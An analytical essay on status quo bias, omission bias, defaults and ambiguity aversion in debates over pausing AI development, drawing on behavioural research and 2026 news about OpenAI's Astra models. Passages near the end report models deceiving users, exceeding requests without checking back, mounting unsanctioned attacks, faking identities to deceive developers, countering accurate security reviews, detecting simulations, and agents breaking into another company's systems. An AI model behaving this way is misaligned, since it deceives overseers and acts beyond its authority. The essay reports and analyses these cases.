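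The car question may have failed because changing the colour of a car on order costs nothing and holds no surprises, as Xiao and colleagues point out, while a new job could mean moving house and having unpleasant coworkers. Participants may have read such drawbacks into the story although nobody mentioned them. If so, the questionnaires partly measure ordinary prudence. One failed question out of four is too little evidence to say how much.

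### How strong are defaults?

Researchers usually measure the default effect by comparing an opt-out choice, in which people get something unless they decline it, with an opt-in choice, in which they get it only if they ask. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets covering nearly 74,000 people. On average, opt-out raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations, which most researchers would call a medium effect. For yes-or-no choices, it raised the share of people accepting by about 27 percentage points.

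The effects varied widely around the average. Forty-six were clearly positive, ten were indistinguishable from zero and two were negative. Defaults worked best in consumer choices and less well in environmental ones. They also had more effect when people took the default as a recommendation, or felt that they already had what they would be giving up. This suggests that the default effect is partly a response to information and partly attachment to the status quo.

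A review like this can exaggerate an effect if researchers leave their failures unpublished. Jachimowicz and colleagues found no sign of that. One of their tests suggested that studies with larger effects were missing, though such tests are unreliable when results vary so much. Reviewers quoted in *Understanding the impact of status quo bias and the default effect on decision-making* (Chambers, 2023) observed that behavioural "nudges" generally look much weaker after correction for unpublished failures, but that defaults seem to be an exception. Van Gestel also noted that in organ donation, the most famous example, opt-out rules clearly increase consent, but the evidence that they increase actual donations is mixed.

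How long people have to decide may matter more than any of this. *The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) found in four experiments, one with a nationally representative sample, that defaults had a larger advantage when people had to decide quickly. When people had longer, the advantage was trivial or absent. This is a reason not to apply the 27-percentage-point figure to a decision that a government debates for months. But a government can also fail to decide, in which case the default takes effect even if no one was swayed by it.

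### Keeping things as they are or doing nothing

In Samuelson and Zeckhauser's questions, a person could keep the status quo by doing nothing. The students may have been attached to the existing arrangement, or they may only have been reluctant to act. Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-quo and omission biases*, set the two against each other by describing cases in which things would change unless somebody acted to prevent it. Baron and Ritov (1994), in *Reference points and omission bias*, later summarised the results:

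| How the choice worked | What people favoured |
|---|---|
| Keeping the status quo took action, and change came without it | Change |
| Keeping the status quo and changing it both took action | Neither |
| Both outcomes were new, and only one of them took action | The one that took no action |

People made these choices out of a preference for inaction. When doing nothing led to change, they let the change happen, and when every option required action, they no longer preferred the status quo. Much of what earlier researchers had called status quo bias was therefore a reluctance to act. The design matters for AI because inaction there also leads to change, since developers will keep building more capable systems unless somebody stops them.

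Later experiments found a status quo bias separate from the reluctance to act. Maurice Schweitzer, like Ritov and Baron, found a preference for inaction when no option was the status quo, but he also found a preference for the status quo when every option required action, which they had not. Baron and Ritov then found a separate status quo bias in their own 1994 experiments. The two tendencies are best treated as distinct, although they usually favor the same option. When Ritov and Baron separated them in their earlier experiments, the reluctance to act was stronger.

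The same asymmetry appears in moral judgments. In a 1991 study, Mark Spranca and colleagues told participants about John, a tennis player who wants his opponent to eat a salad dressing that will make him ill. In one ending, John recommends the dressing. In another, he is about to recommend it when the opponent orders it himself, and John says nothing. Ten of 33 participants thought John behaved worse when he spoke, and none thought the reverse. The other 23 saw no difference, so only a minority showed the bias. According to FORRT's *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, a preregistered replication with 313 people confirmed that participants judge harm more harshly when someone causes it by acting, with differences of at least 0.45 standard deviations.

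Omission bias is weaker when things turn out well. Spranca's group also asked about a runaway train that would kill two men on one track or three on the other. Most participants thought it worse to switch the train towards the three men than to fail to switch it away from them. When the train killed only two, participants were about evenly divided on whether acting or not acting was better.

Some psychologists doubt that the bias is general even for bad outcomes. In *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, Baron and Ritov reviewed studies in which people seemed to prefer action. They also reviewed work by Robert Prentice and Jonathan Koehler suggesting that researchers sometimes mistake a preference for what is normal for a preference for inaction. The two are easy to confuse because doing nothing is usually normal. But when a doctor is treating a patient with pneumonia, withholding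 the usual antibiotics would be abnormal.

### Why people leave things alone

Loss aversion is the usual explanation for status quo bias. Suppose one job pays better and another is in a nicer town, and a person with neither job is indifferent between them because each advantage is worth 10 to her. If she already has one of the jobs, switching means losing its advantage to gain the other. With a loss aversion coefficient of 2.25, the loss feels like 22.5 and the gain like 10, so she stays in whichever job she has.

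Loss aversion cannot fully explain status quo bias. Samuelson and Zeckhauser found the bias in questions that described no gains or losses, including the safety budget question, which Xiao's group replicated. David Gal's *Inertia and loss aversion* (2006) notes that the explanation assumes that losing the current option matters more to people than gaining another. Ritov and Baron's results fit poorly with that assumption, since people who dread losing what they have should be willing to act to keep it.

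Loss aversion fits those results better if people take the outcome of doing nothing as their reference point, as Baron and Ritov suggested. Someone deciding about a vaccine would then count its side effects as a loss and the illness it prevents as a gain. But some participants in an earlier experiment on vaccination would not accept any risk from a vaccine, although the flu it prevented could kill. Loss aversion could explain their refusal only if they gave the gain no weight at all.

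Regret is another likely cause. In 1994 Baron and Ritov asked 62 students in Israel to compare two investors who had each made 6,000 shekels and missed a chance to make 10,000. One had switched shares, and the other had considered switching but decided against it. Sixty-eight percent thought the investor who did nothing would feel better, and 31% chose the one who had switched. The split was almost the same when both investors had lost money. When each investor had ended up with the better of the two possible results, 55 to 58% thought the one who had switched would be happier, though that small majority could be due to chance.

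The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller explained this pattern by arguing that people find it easier to imagine not having done something they did than having done something they didn't, so a bad result hurts more when it follows an action. A person who wants to avoid that pain will do nothing. But regret also depends on norms. Samuelson and Zeckhauser observe that parents who would never leave a sleeping baby alone during a 15-minute errand will happily take the baby along in the car, though the drive is arguably about ten times as dangerous. Taking the baby is the more active choice, but it is also what a good parent is expected to do.

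If norms and good reasons protect people from regret, doing nothing should not always feel safe. Xiao and colleagues cite 2002 work by Terry Connolly and Marcel Zeelenberg on how far regret depends on whether a choice was justified. An official who had ignored repeated warnings would find inaction hard to justify after a disaster, and might regret it more than a failed attempt to help. Regret could therefore favour a pause after a serious AI accident even if it favoured continuing before one.

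People also stick with the status quo because deciding takes effort. Understanding a single health plan is tedious, so an employee might compare her own plan with one or two others and ignore the rest. Her current plan then has an advantage because it is always among those she considers. Every year, members of a large American pension scheme for teachers could change for free how they divided their contributions between shares and bonds, but only 28% had ever done so. Just one in three thought their original choice had been informed. Few of those who had never changed could give a particular reason, which suggests that most had avoided the decision rather than chosen to keep their original split.

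Keeping an earlier answer to save effort is reasonable when a careful analysis takes a lot of work and little has changed since the last one. It is less reasonable for someone who guessed the first time, as a quarter of the scheme's members said they had.

People may also infer that an existing arrangement has been tested. A student told that officials already spend 70% of a safety budget on car design might assume that they had a reason. Samuelson and Zeckhauser thought this could explain some of the bias in that question, which gave no other information about how well the programmes worked. The inference is sound if somebody competent compared the options, or if the arrangement has survived conditions like those ahead. But psychologists have found that people tend to assume that whatever exists, or has existed for a long time, is good, often without considering whether anyone tested it.

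Money already spent can also bias people toward continuing. Investigators of the Teton Dam's 1976 collapse in Idaho found that the federal agency responsible had never stopped building a dam once it had started, even when it discovered safety flaws. Lockheed kept producing an unprofitable airliner in the hope of recovering its investment, and its shares rose 18% the day after it announced that it would stop. Executives who have spent billions on data centres for AI may be reluctant to pause development for similar reasons.

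### Rejecting a reform that would help most people

All these explanations begin with how an individual thinks, but a group can favour the status quo even if none of its members does. In *Resistance to Reform*, Fernandez and Rodrik (1991) showed how this can happen when voters know how a reform will affect the country but not how it will affect them.

In their simplest case, with dollar amounts added for convenience, a country has 100 voters. A reform would give $20 each to 60 of them and take $20 from each of the other 40, for a net gain of $400. If everyone knew who would benefit, the reform would pass by 60 votes to 40.

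Now suppose that only 40 of the winners know who they are, because they already work in the industry that will grow. The other 60 voters work in the industry that will shrink. Twenty of them will find better jobs and gain $20, and 40 will lose $20, but nobody can tell in advance who will be who. Each of them therefore expects to get

(20 × $20 − 40 × $20) / 60 = −$6.67.

All 60 vote against the reform, and it fails by 60 to 40, although most of the country would have been better off. Every voter has reasoned correctly. None is averse to risk, ambiguity or loss, none is attached to the present arrangement, and they all agree about how many people will gain.

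Uncertainty can also lead voters to pass a reform that hurts most of them. Suppose 10 of 100 voters are sure to gain $30. The other 90 don't know whether they will be among the 20 who gain $30 or the 70 who lose $6, so each expects to gain $2. Everybody votes for the reform, and 70 of the 100 end up worse off.

The status quo has the advantage because voters find out who gains and who loses only after a reform passes. Once the second reform is in force, the 70 losers know who they are and can vote to repeal it. The voters who rejected the first reform never find out who would have gained, so they have no reason to change their minds, and a good reform keeps failing. Voters who expect a repeal may also reject a reform that they would have accepted as permanent, because it isn't worth retraining for a new industry that will lose its advantage in a few years.

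Fernandez and Rodrik wanted to explain why governments in South Korea, Taiwan, Chile and Turkey had to impose freer trade against the wishes of business owners, who became its firmest defenders once it was in place. Their model fits that history, but the four cases are weak support for it because they were chosen because they fit.

An obvious remedy is for the winners to compensate the losers. In the first example, the 60 winners could pay the 40 losers $20 each and still be $400 better off in total. But once the reform has passed, the winners are a majority and can vote to stop paying, so voters who foresee this will not trust the offer.

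Antonio Ciccone's comment on the model, also called *Resistance to Reform* (2004), weakens the claim that the losers will repeal an unpopular reform. A reform gives people an incentive to move into the activities it rewards. Those who have moved will then vote to keep it, even if they would have voted against it had they known from the start how they would fare. An adopted reform can therefore gain supporters, which makes the first vote matter even more than Fernandez and Rodrik thought.

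The model makes it harder to call resistance to change a bias. Voters may reject a reform, or oppose it in polls, whether or not they have status quo bias. Showing a bias requires finding, as Samuelson and Zeckhauser did, that people's choices change when only the "status quo" label moves from one option to another. It is easier to call the outcome a mistake, since the country in the example did forgo $400, but persuading its voters to think more clearly would not have helped. They needed to know who would gain or to have a credible promise of compensation.

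The same reasoning can explain opposition to a pause or support for one. An office worker may vote to slow AI down because she does not know whether it will raise her pay or replace her, and a patient may vote against slowing it because he does not know whether a delay would deprive him of a cure. Neither vote has to come from a bias against new technology or towards the present course. But the model assumes that voters learn nothing while the status quo lasts, which is doubtful for AI. If development continues, people will gradually discover whose jobs it takes and whose illnesses it cures, so voters who reject a pause this year may have good reason to support one later.

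## Which option people see as the status quo

The students in Samuelson and Zeckhauser's experiments and the voters in Fernandez and Rodrik's model know which option is the status quo, but people choosing between pausing and continuing AI development often disagree about it. Each side can sincerely believe that the other is asking for change, because "the status quo" can mean the present state of the world, the present policy, the present rate of change, or the default.

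### Four meanings of the status quo

| Meaning of "status quo" | Effect of a pause | Effect of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| State of the world: no AI far more capable than today's | Largely keeps it | Changes it |
| Policy: developers choose what to train | Changes it | Keeps it |
| Rate of change: how fast AI systems improve | Lowers it | Keeps it or lets it rise |
| Default: what happens if nobody decides | Depends on who is deciding | Depends on who is deciding |

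People can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether pausing or continuing AI development preserves the status quo. Someone thinking about the state of the world will see a pause as leaving things alone and superintelligence as a drastic change, while someone thinking about policy will see a pause as a new restriction on an industry that has mostly set its own pace.

A long pause would not fully preserve the state of the world either. Nora Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay for an online debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that most proposals would leave the development of computer chips alone. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a given sum could buy doubled about every 2.5 years. If that continued, the same money would buy 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. Language models do better when they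 can try many answers and check their own work, so cheaper chips would make existing models more capable even if nobody trained a new one. This matters little for a short pause, since the same money would buy only about 15% more computing power after six months.

The present rate of change is harder to define because it may itself be rising. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that the capabilities of the most advanced models "are rapidly accelerating". Suppose that AI improves by 10 points this year and would improve by 20 next year without new limits. A law that held next year's improvement to 10 points would keep the present rate of change, though nearly everyone would call it a slowdown. A person who likes the current speed of progress therefore has a reason to support some limits if she expects AI to start automating AI research,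 because she would then expect progress to speed up under the present policy.

### What happens if nobody decides

If a legislature does nothing, developers can go on training. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) complained in September that without a framework for governments to assess whether new models are safe to release, the public has to rely on companies' good intentions. Officials can still intervene informally. According to Stan (2026), *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, the Trump administration asked OpenAI in June to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, approving access customer by customer. This made "no access" the default for each customer, but the request applied to the release of a finished model and didn't change the default for training.

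AI development continues if legislators do nothing. If omission bias affects them as it affects study participants, they will feel less responsible for an AI disaster they failed to prevent than for a cure delayed by a pause they enacted.

For the head of an AI laboratory, by contrast, continuing requires a long series of actions. Somebody has to commit staff and computing power before a training run can start, and somebody has to approve a finished model before customers can use it. If everyone at the laboratory did nothing, it would start no training runs and release no models, though a run already in progress would continue until someone stopped it. Budgets and launch dates can still make each action feel like the natural next step.

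A laboratory can also choose its default in advance. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on dangerous capabilities, had committed it to pausing development of any model that reached a "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk. In August OpenAI concluded that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached that level. Continuing as planned would then have required deciding to break the policy.

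OpenAI introduced a similar default on a smaller scale after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. When its monitoring software detects that a model has probably crossed an important security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even if they have not shown that anything has gone wrong.

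A company can drop a default of this kind whenever it wants. Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outpaced its ability to control them, but it rolled back that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

A laboratory head also has to consider what rivals will do by default. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, shows why with a simple game. Two developers each decide whether to build a powerful AI, which costs 1 unit. If either of them builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster in which both lose 10. If there is no disaster, a developer who built alone takes 10 from the other, while two builders take nothing from each other. Building alone is therefore worth

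−1 + 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 10 = −1.

The other results follow in the same way:

| Developer's choice | Rival builds | Rival does not build |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −6 | −1 |
| Do not build | −10 | 0 |

Each developer does best by copying the other, so neither gains by being the only one to stop or the only one to start. Racing and restraint can therefore both persist, and whichever is in place will seem normal to the people involved.

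Grace made up these numbers and notes that human extinction would be far worse than ten times the cost of the research. A larger loss strengthens her point. With a loss of 10, copying the rival is the best choice when the chance of disaster is between 45% and 90%. A developer should always build below that range and never build above it. With a loss of 100, the range runs from about 8% to 90%. The upper limit doesn't change because a developer whose rival is building faces the same risk of disaster either way. This depends on Grace's assumption that a second builder adds nothing to the danger, which favors racing.

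In a game like this, a credible sign that rivals will stop can change a developer's choice even if estimates of the danger stay the same. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seems to have been looking for such a sign. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September Altman talked to his staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, though agreement might be hard to reach.

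An ordinary citizen can do little alone to change the outcome, so for her the default is whatever companies and governments do. Grace quotes a nationally representative British survey, carried out before 2023, in which respondents felt that they had no control over AI's development. Some blamed the power of corporations or government, and others thought that technology takes its own course. Respondents heard eight stories about AI's future, and only the two about easier and longer lives made them more excited than concerned. People can evidently dislike where AI is heading and still see it as what will happen anyway.

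### Who has to prove their case

Both sides also argue about the burden of proof. Belrose hopes her readers will agree that "the burden of proof is on those who advocate for such a moratorium", because governments don't pause most new technologies. She would support such heavy-handed action only if the benefits clearly and significantly outweighed the drawbacks. Grace, by contrast, thinks that before anyone has studied the details, the first guess about whether to try slowing some AI research should be a strong "probably". She holds this view tentatively and mainly asks people to think about the question before dismissing it.

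Expected utility theory recommends the better option, however small its advantage. A burden of proof requires one option to be better by some margin. In the earlier example, where a pause is worth 60 and continuing is worth 100 or 0, pausing is better when the chance of catastrophe is above 40%. If a pause has to be better by at least 10, the chance must be at least 50%. If continuing has to be better by at least 10, developers may continue only when the chance is at most 30%. The burden of proof therefore changes the conclusion only for people whose estimates lie between 30% and 50%.

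Both the size of the margin and the comparison that justifies it are open to argument. Belrose compares AI with new technologies in general. One reader objected in the comments on her essay that most technologies have practically no chance of causing a catastrophe, so the usual presumption in their favour does not extend to one that might. This is a good objection to the comparison, but it does not fully answer Belrose, who disputes whether a pause would make AI safer. A pause might not do so even if AI is very dangerous.

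Grace concludes that "restraint is not radical" after comparing AI with seemingly valuable technologies that people have held back for safety or ethical reasons. Her examples include nuclear power, genetically modified food and geoengineering. Countries with very different cultures have also refrained from cloning humans, apparently without any explicit agreement.

Grace's examples show that restraint is common, but some make it look unwise. According to Grace, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterial infection, from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. If the ban delayed a working vaccine, an opponent of an AI pause could cite it as an argument against pausing. Grace describes much of this caution as probably excessive.

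The two comparisons are compatible. Governments leave most inventions alone and strictly control a few that could do great harm. A company must show regulators that a new medicine is safe before selling it, but can sell a new spreadsheet program without showing them anything. Who should bear the burden of proof for AI depends partly on whether AI is more like a medicine or a spreadsheet, and that depends on how dangerous AI is. Assigning the burden of proof therefore requires at least a rough estimate of the danger.

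Grace also gives a psychological reason why advocates of a slowdown seem to need the stronger argument. Asking people to slow down feels like interfering in their project, while working on one's own project seems to need no defence. She rejects this intuition because AI researchers have no moral right to endanger the world, so people who ask them to be careful are not taking anything that belongs to them. On this view, the developers are the ones acting, and people who want a pause are asking to be left alone.

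In her experience, people who worried about AI would eagerly take on huge technical problems, such as designing a safe superintelligence, but dismissed slowing AI down as too ambitious. She admits that she saw only part of a large community, and she was writing in 2022. Slowing down has since gained much more support, as shown by letters from the Future of Life Institute and from AI companies' own employees.

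### The default future

Belrose also uses "default" for a forecast. In one heading, she calls slow takeoff "the default" and warns readers not to ruin it with a pause. She means that AI improves in modest steps, so researchers can use each well-tested generation of systems to help make the next one safe. She expects a slow takeoff because each improvement takes much more computing power than the last. In a fast takeoff, a few systems would suddenly become far more capable, and people might have no time to notice and correct mistakes.

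Belrose shares the worry that better chips would let AI jump ahead in a fast takeoff once a pause ended. Ending the pause gradually would soften the jump, but she doubts that real governments would manage to do so.

For Belrose, the status quo worth protecting is a trajectory that a pause would disturb. Calling that trajectory the default does not settle whether it exists, which is an empirical question. Grace considers the same argument, that fast progress now could mean smoother progress later, and thinks it could go either way. The forecast of smoother progress has also become harder to rely on since 2023, because developers now expect AI systems to do much of the work of improving AI, which could make the steps in progress larger even without a pause.

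If Belrose is right that a pause would make catastrophe more likely, then pausing is the worse option, wherever the burden of proof lies. But one of her main reasons, like Amodei's similar objection, is much weaker now. She argued that a pause would confine safety researchers to models like GPT-4, which they could already align well, meaning they could get the models to try to do what users wanted. Today's models still misbehave in ways that developers don't know how to prevent. Her argument about chips doesn't depend on which models are current and remains serious.

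### When a pause becomes the status quo

If a pause became law, it would become the status quo, and someone would have to act to end it. Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) divides past technology moratoriums into those that ended soon and those that became indefinite bans. His examples of short ones include the voluntary 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms, and the 2014 moratorium on experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Barnett thinks an indefinite AI pause is somewhat plausible and would be substantially worse than a brief one.

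Grace finds the fear that AI research would never restart so strange that she suspects she is missing part of the argument. She expects any delay to be finite by default. The history of the DNA moratorium gives some support to both views. The moratorium was short, but Grace points out that its organisers followed it with lasting guidelines that prohibited certain experiments. Researchers returned to work under a new status quo that was less restrictive than a ban but more restrictive than before.

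Samuelson and Zeckhauser's rule gives a rough estimate of how much support for a pause could depend on which policy is already in place. Suppose 45% of people would choose a pause if neither option were the status quo. According to the rule, about 37% would choose it if continuing were the current policy, and about 54% if a pause were already in force. A majority would therefore reject a pause if continuing were the policy but keep one already in force. The rule predicts this reversal whenever between about 40% and 60% of people would choose a pause with neither option as the status quo.

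The rule comes from students' answers to hypothetical questions in the 1980s, so these percentages are not a forecast. They do suggest that when opinion is fairly evenly divided, the first decision could have lasting effects. Supporters of a temporary pause therefore have a reason to write the end date into the law, so that the pause ends by default. Opponents who fear an indefinite ban have even more reason to insist on an end date.

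### How wording chooses the status quo

The wording of a question can also decide which option looks like the status quo. Consider two questions that a pollster might ask about AI:

- "Companies are training increasingly capable AI systems. Should the government make them stop for six months?"
- "No AI system today is far more capable than humans at everything. Should the government allow companies to build one?"

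Both opening sentences are true, but one presents development as already under way and the other presents a world without superintelligence as the starting point. If status quo bias affects people's answers, the first wording should increase support for continuing and the second should increase support for restraint.

A difference between the answers would not be enough to show a bias, though. The first question is about a six-month pause and the second about superintelligence, and a person could consistently oppose the pause and want to ban superintelligence. "Yes" also means restraint in the first question and permission in the second, which matters because some respondents tend to agree with whatever they are asked. A fair experiment would describe the same policy to everyone, randomly vary which option it presented as current, and make "yes" mean restraint for half the respondents and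 permission for the other half.

Varying the status quo between respondents is harder for AI than it was for Samuelson and Zeckhauser, who could tell one student that an imaginary great-uncle had left shares and another that he had left bonds. A pollster who told half the respondents that a ban on AI training was already in force would be lying, unless the question was about an imaginary country. Respondents might also reasonably treat an existing policy as a sign that somebody had studied the matter, as the students may have done with the road safety budget.

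Companies prefer the term "pacing", which Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) calls more anodyne. OpenAI described its two-week halt as evidence that it was "pacing model development". "Pause" implies that development is the normal condition and someone is interrupting it, whereas "pacing" implies that somebody is always choosing a speed, so going fast needs a reason as much as going slowly does. "Pacing" also commits a company to less. It is unclear whether companies chose the word for either reason.

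### The case of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release a finished model may be a sign that the default inside the leading laboratories has begun to change. The company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), but confirmed on September 28 that it would not. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

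Jain said that OpenAI's model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what a user had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that it had also become more persistent in completing tasks, which was useful but which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. According to Jackson, it had done worse on deception than earlier models.

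Reporters disagreed about what to call OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont called it a delay, while Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, called it a cancellation. "Delay" suggests that release is still the default and will come later, whereas "cancellation" suggests it is not. Each word is partly accurate, because OpenAI gave up that version but said it would use the same base model (the underlying system on which it builds finished versions) for future versions of GPT-6. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

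A pause here means a pause in training more capable systems, so shelving a release also does not count as one. OpenAI had been releasing models quickly before it shelved GPT-6.1. It launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September, and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before the decision, as Gangwar notes. The decision changed what customers could buy in October but left the company free to keep improving its models.

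The case of GPT-6.1 Astra also doesn't show who now bears the burden of proof. The model did badly on its tests, so a company could have shelved it whoever bore that burden. To find out, one would need to know what a company does when its tests are inconclusive. If it releases the model anyway, the people who want caution have to prove that the model is dangerous, and if it holds the model back, the developers have to prove that it is safe.

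OpenAI's decisions in August are better evidence of a change, although they attracted less attention. For two weeks, the company paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, on the latest models it intended to release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until smaller runs had produced more evidence of alignment. OpenAI did this because the evidence in the run's favour was still too weak, and did not say that the run had failed a test. This places the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead.

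OpenAI wrote that the new security measures had caused expensive delays to its research, and it estimated that monitoring a model took roughly 20% as much computing power as running it. A company that only wanted to look careful could probably have spent less. Still, two weeks is a short time, and OpenAI decided for itself when it had seen enough evidence.

The decisions about GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra may also show a bias towards whatever is already in use. On the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Britain's AI Security Institute published tests of GPT-6 Astra, which was already on the market. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models, according to Jackson. It created fake identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation,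 but it also attacked targets that it described as real.

OpenAI held back the new model, GPT-6.1, and left the existing one on sale. A tendency to judge the harm from releasing a model more harshly than the harm from failing to withdraw one could explain the difference, but this hasn't been established. There are also good reasons to treat the models differently. By OpenAI's own account, GPT-6.1 was more deceptive, and withdrawing a product disrupts customers who already depend on it.

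It is even less clear that the default has moved across the industry. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing or staging some of their work but that "neither is stopping". Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. After the shelving in September, some of OpenAI's users promised to switch to Anthropic's models, and Jackson expected companies further behind to be tempted to rush out their own. If a company that holds back loses customers and falls behind its rivals, other companies will continue to treat releasing the next model as normal.

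Jackson thought that OpenAI had made the right decision but that no private company should be the one to make it. A reader replied that only a model's creator can decide not to release it. That is true as long as no law says otherwise, and Jackson wants to change the law. If governments had to approve each powerful model, official inaction would keep a model off the market.

OpenAI has since proposed to change the default for training as well. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary on ai-today.org, describes a company post calling for rules that would apply to all developers. At each of a series of capability thresholds, developers would have to stop unless they could show that they had adequate safeguards. The proposal does not specify the thresholds or what developers would have to show to pass them, and a lenient test could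 leave the pace of development almost unchanged.

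## When ambiguity and the status quo pull together or apart

People can disagree about whether pausing or continuing is the status quo, and about which has the less well-known odds, so there are four possible combinations. The table gives the prediction in each case for someone who is both averse to ambiguity and biased towards the status quo.

| Seen as the status quo | Continuing seen as more ambiguous | Pause seen as more ambiguous |
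|---|---|---|
| A world without superintelligence | Both attitudes favour a pause | Status quo bias favours a pause, ambiguity aversion favours continuing |
| Letting developers choose what to train | Status quo bias favours continuing, ambiguity aversion favours a pause | Both attitudes favour continuing |

Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence often want to keep the world as it is and think nobody can predict what superintelligence would do to it, so status quo bias and ambiguity aversion both favour a pause. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines a proposed treaty for such a ban, connected with Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Because nobody knows when further progress would produce superintelligence, countries that signed would have to stop all work that brought it materially closer. The paper lists extinction as the harm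 from wrongly refusing to sign. Wrongly halting would mean losing the benefits of AI and risking falling behind countries that stay out or cheat.

Ambiguity aversion and status quo bias both favour continuing on Belrose's view, because she treats steady development as the default and fears that a pause would end in a sudden, unpredictable jump.

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* are a plausible example of people in whom ambiguity aversion and status quo bias conflict. They feared where the present course could lead but did not yet ask anyone to change it. A reluctant racer faces the opposite conflict. He would be glad if nobody ever built superintelligence but fears that a pause would let a secret or hostile project build it first. Amodei shares some of that fear, though he is hardly reluctant, since he also expects great benefits.

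Holding one of these positions is not evidence of ambiguity aversion or status quo bias, because these people all give reasons that someone with neither could accept.

The effect of uncertainty also depends on what people are unsure about. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that can race to build superintelligence or agree to pause. If both are confident that superintelligence is possible and neither fears a catastrophe enough to pause, they race, the one behind out of desperation and the one ahead out of self-confidence. Moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build it makes a mutual pause rational under a wider range of conditions, because neither country can be sure that racing would produce superintelligence. This effect does not depend on a dislike of unknown odds.

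People who doubt the value of a pause often question how much good the extra time would do. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models how fast to develop AI when nobody knows how productive safety research will be. In that model, a short pause is worth more if much of the danger still lies ahead and if researchers' findings stay useful for longer. Someone who can't estimate either of these factors has a reason to regard the benefits of a pause as ambiguous too.

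### Bewley's rule

Ambiguity can keep people with the status quo even if they have no attachment to it. The economist Truman Bewley explained how in 1986, and *Monetary Policy-Making in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty* (2000), a paper from Australia's central bank, sets out his model. ("Knightian uncertainty" is another name for ambiguity.) Bewley's decision maker prefers option *f* to option *g* only if

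EU(*f*, *p*) > EU(*g*, *p*) for every *p* in *C*,

where *C* is again her set of priors. If *f* is better under some priors and *g* under others, she has no preference between them. Bewley therefore added an inertia assumption, that she keeps her current option unless an alternative is better under every prior.

Without that assumption, she could make two swaps that each seem harmless but together leave her worse off. Suppose again that the chance of catastrophe could reasonably be anything from 1% to 50%, so continuing is worth between 50 and 99, and that a pause is worth 60. She has no preference between the two, so she might swap the pause for continuing. Later she might swap continuing for a badly designed pause worth 55, since she has no preference there either. She would then have a pause worth 55 instead of one worth 60.

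Under the inertia assumption, she keeps the status quo. If developers are free to continue, she lets them, because pausing would be worse if the chance of catastrophe were 1%. If a pause is already in force, she keeps it, because continuing would be worse if the chance were 50%. Under maxmin, she would compare only the lowest values, 50 for continuing and 60 for pausing, so she would choose the pause in both cases. The table adds two other ranges.

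| Reasonable chances of catastrophe | Value of continuing | Bewley's rule, if continuing is current | Bewley's rule, if a pause is current | Maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 30% | 70 to 99 | Continue | Continue | Continue |
| 1% to 50% | 50 to 99 | Continue | Pause | Pause |
| 45% to 70% | 30 to 55 | Pause | Pause | Pause |

Bewley's decision maker would need evidence ruling out every chance of catastrophe below 40% to start a pause, and every chance above 40% to end one. Most of the published ranges of expert opinion include chances both above and below 40%, so with these utilities she would rarely switch between pausing and continuing.

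The rule is less helpful for AI than for most decisions because people must first agree on which option is the status quo. Two people with the same utilities and the same range of estimates could both follow it and still disagree about a pause. Discussing the probabilities further would not resolve their disagreement unless it greatly narrowed the range.

Narrowing the range of reasonable estimates makes change easier. *Monetary Policy-Making in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty* applies this idea to interest rates. A central bank that follows Bewley's rule keeps its rate while that rate is within the range that could be right, and moves it in a single step once it falls outside that range. A government that applied the rule to AI might do nothing through years of growing concern, then change course abruptly once no reasonable estimate was reassuring.

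By contrast, several studies cited in the paper found that central banks that guard against the worst case would change interest rates more strongly than banks that ignored the ambiguity. In the worst case, interest rates have little influence on the economy, so the bank has to move them further to get the same result. The paper argues for Bewley's approach for central banks, partly because their officials usually talk about the balance of risks and seldom about worst cases.

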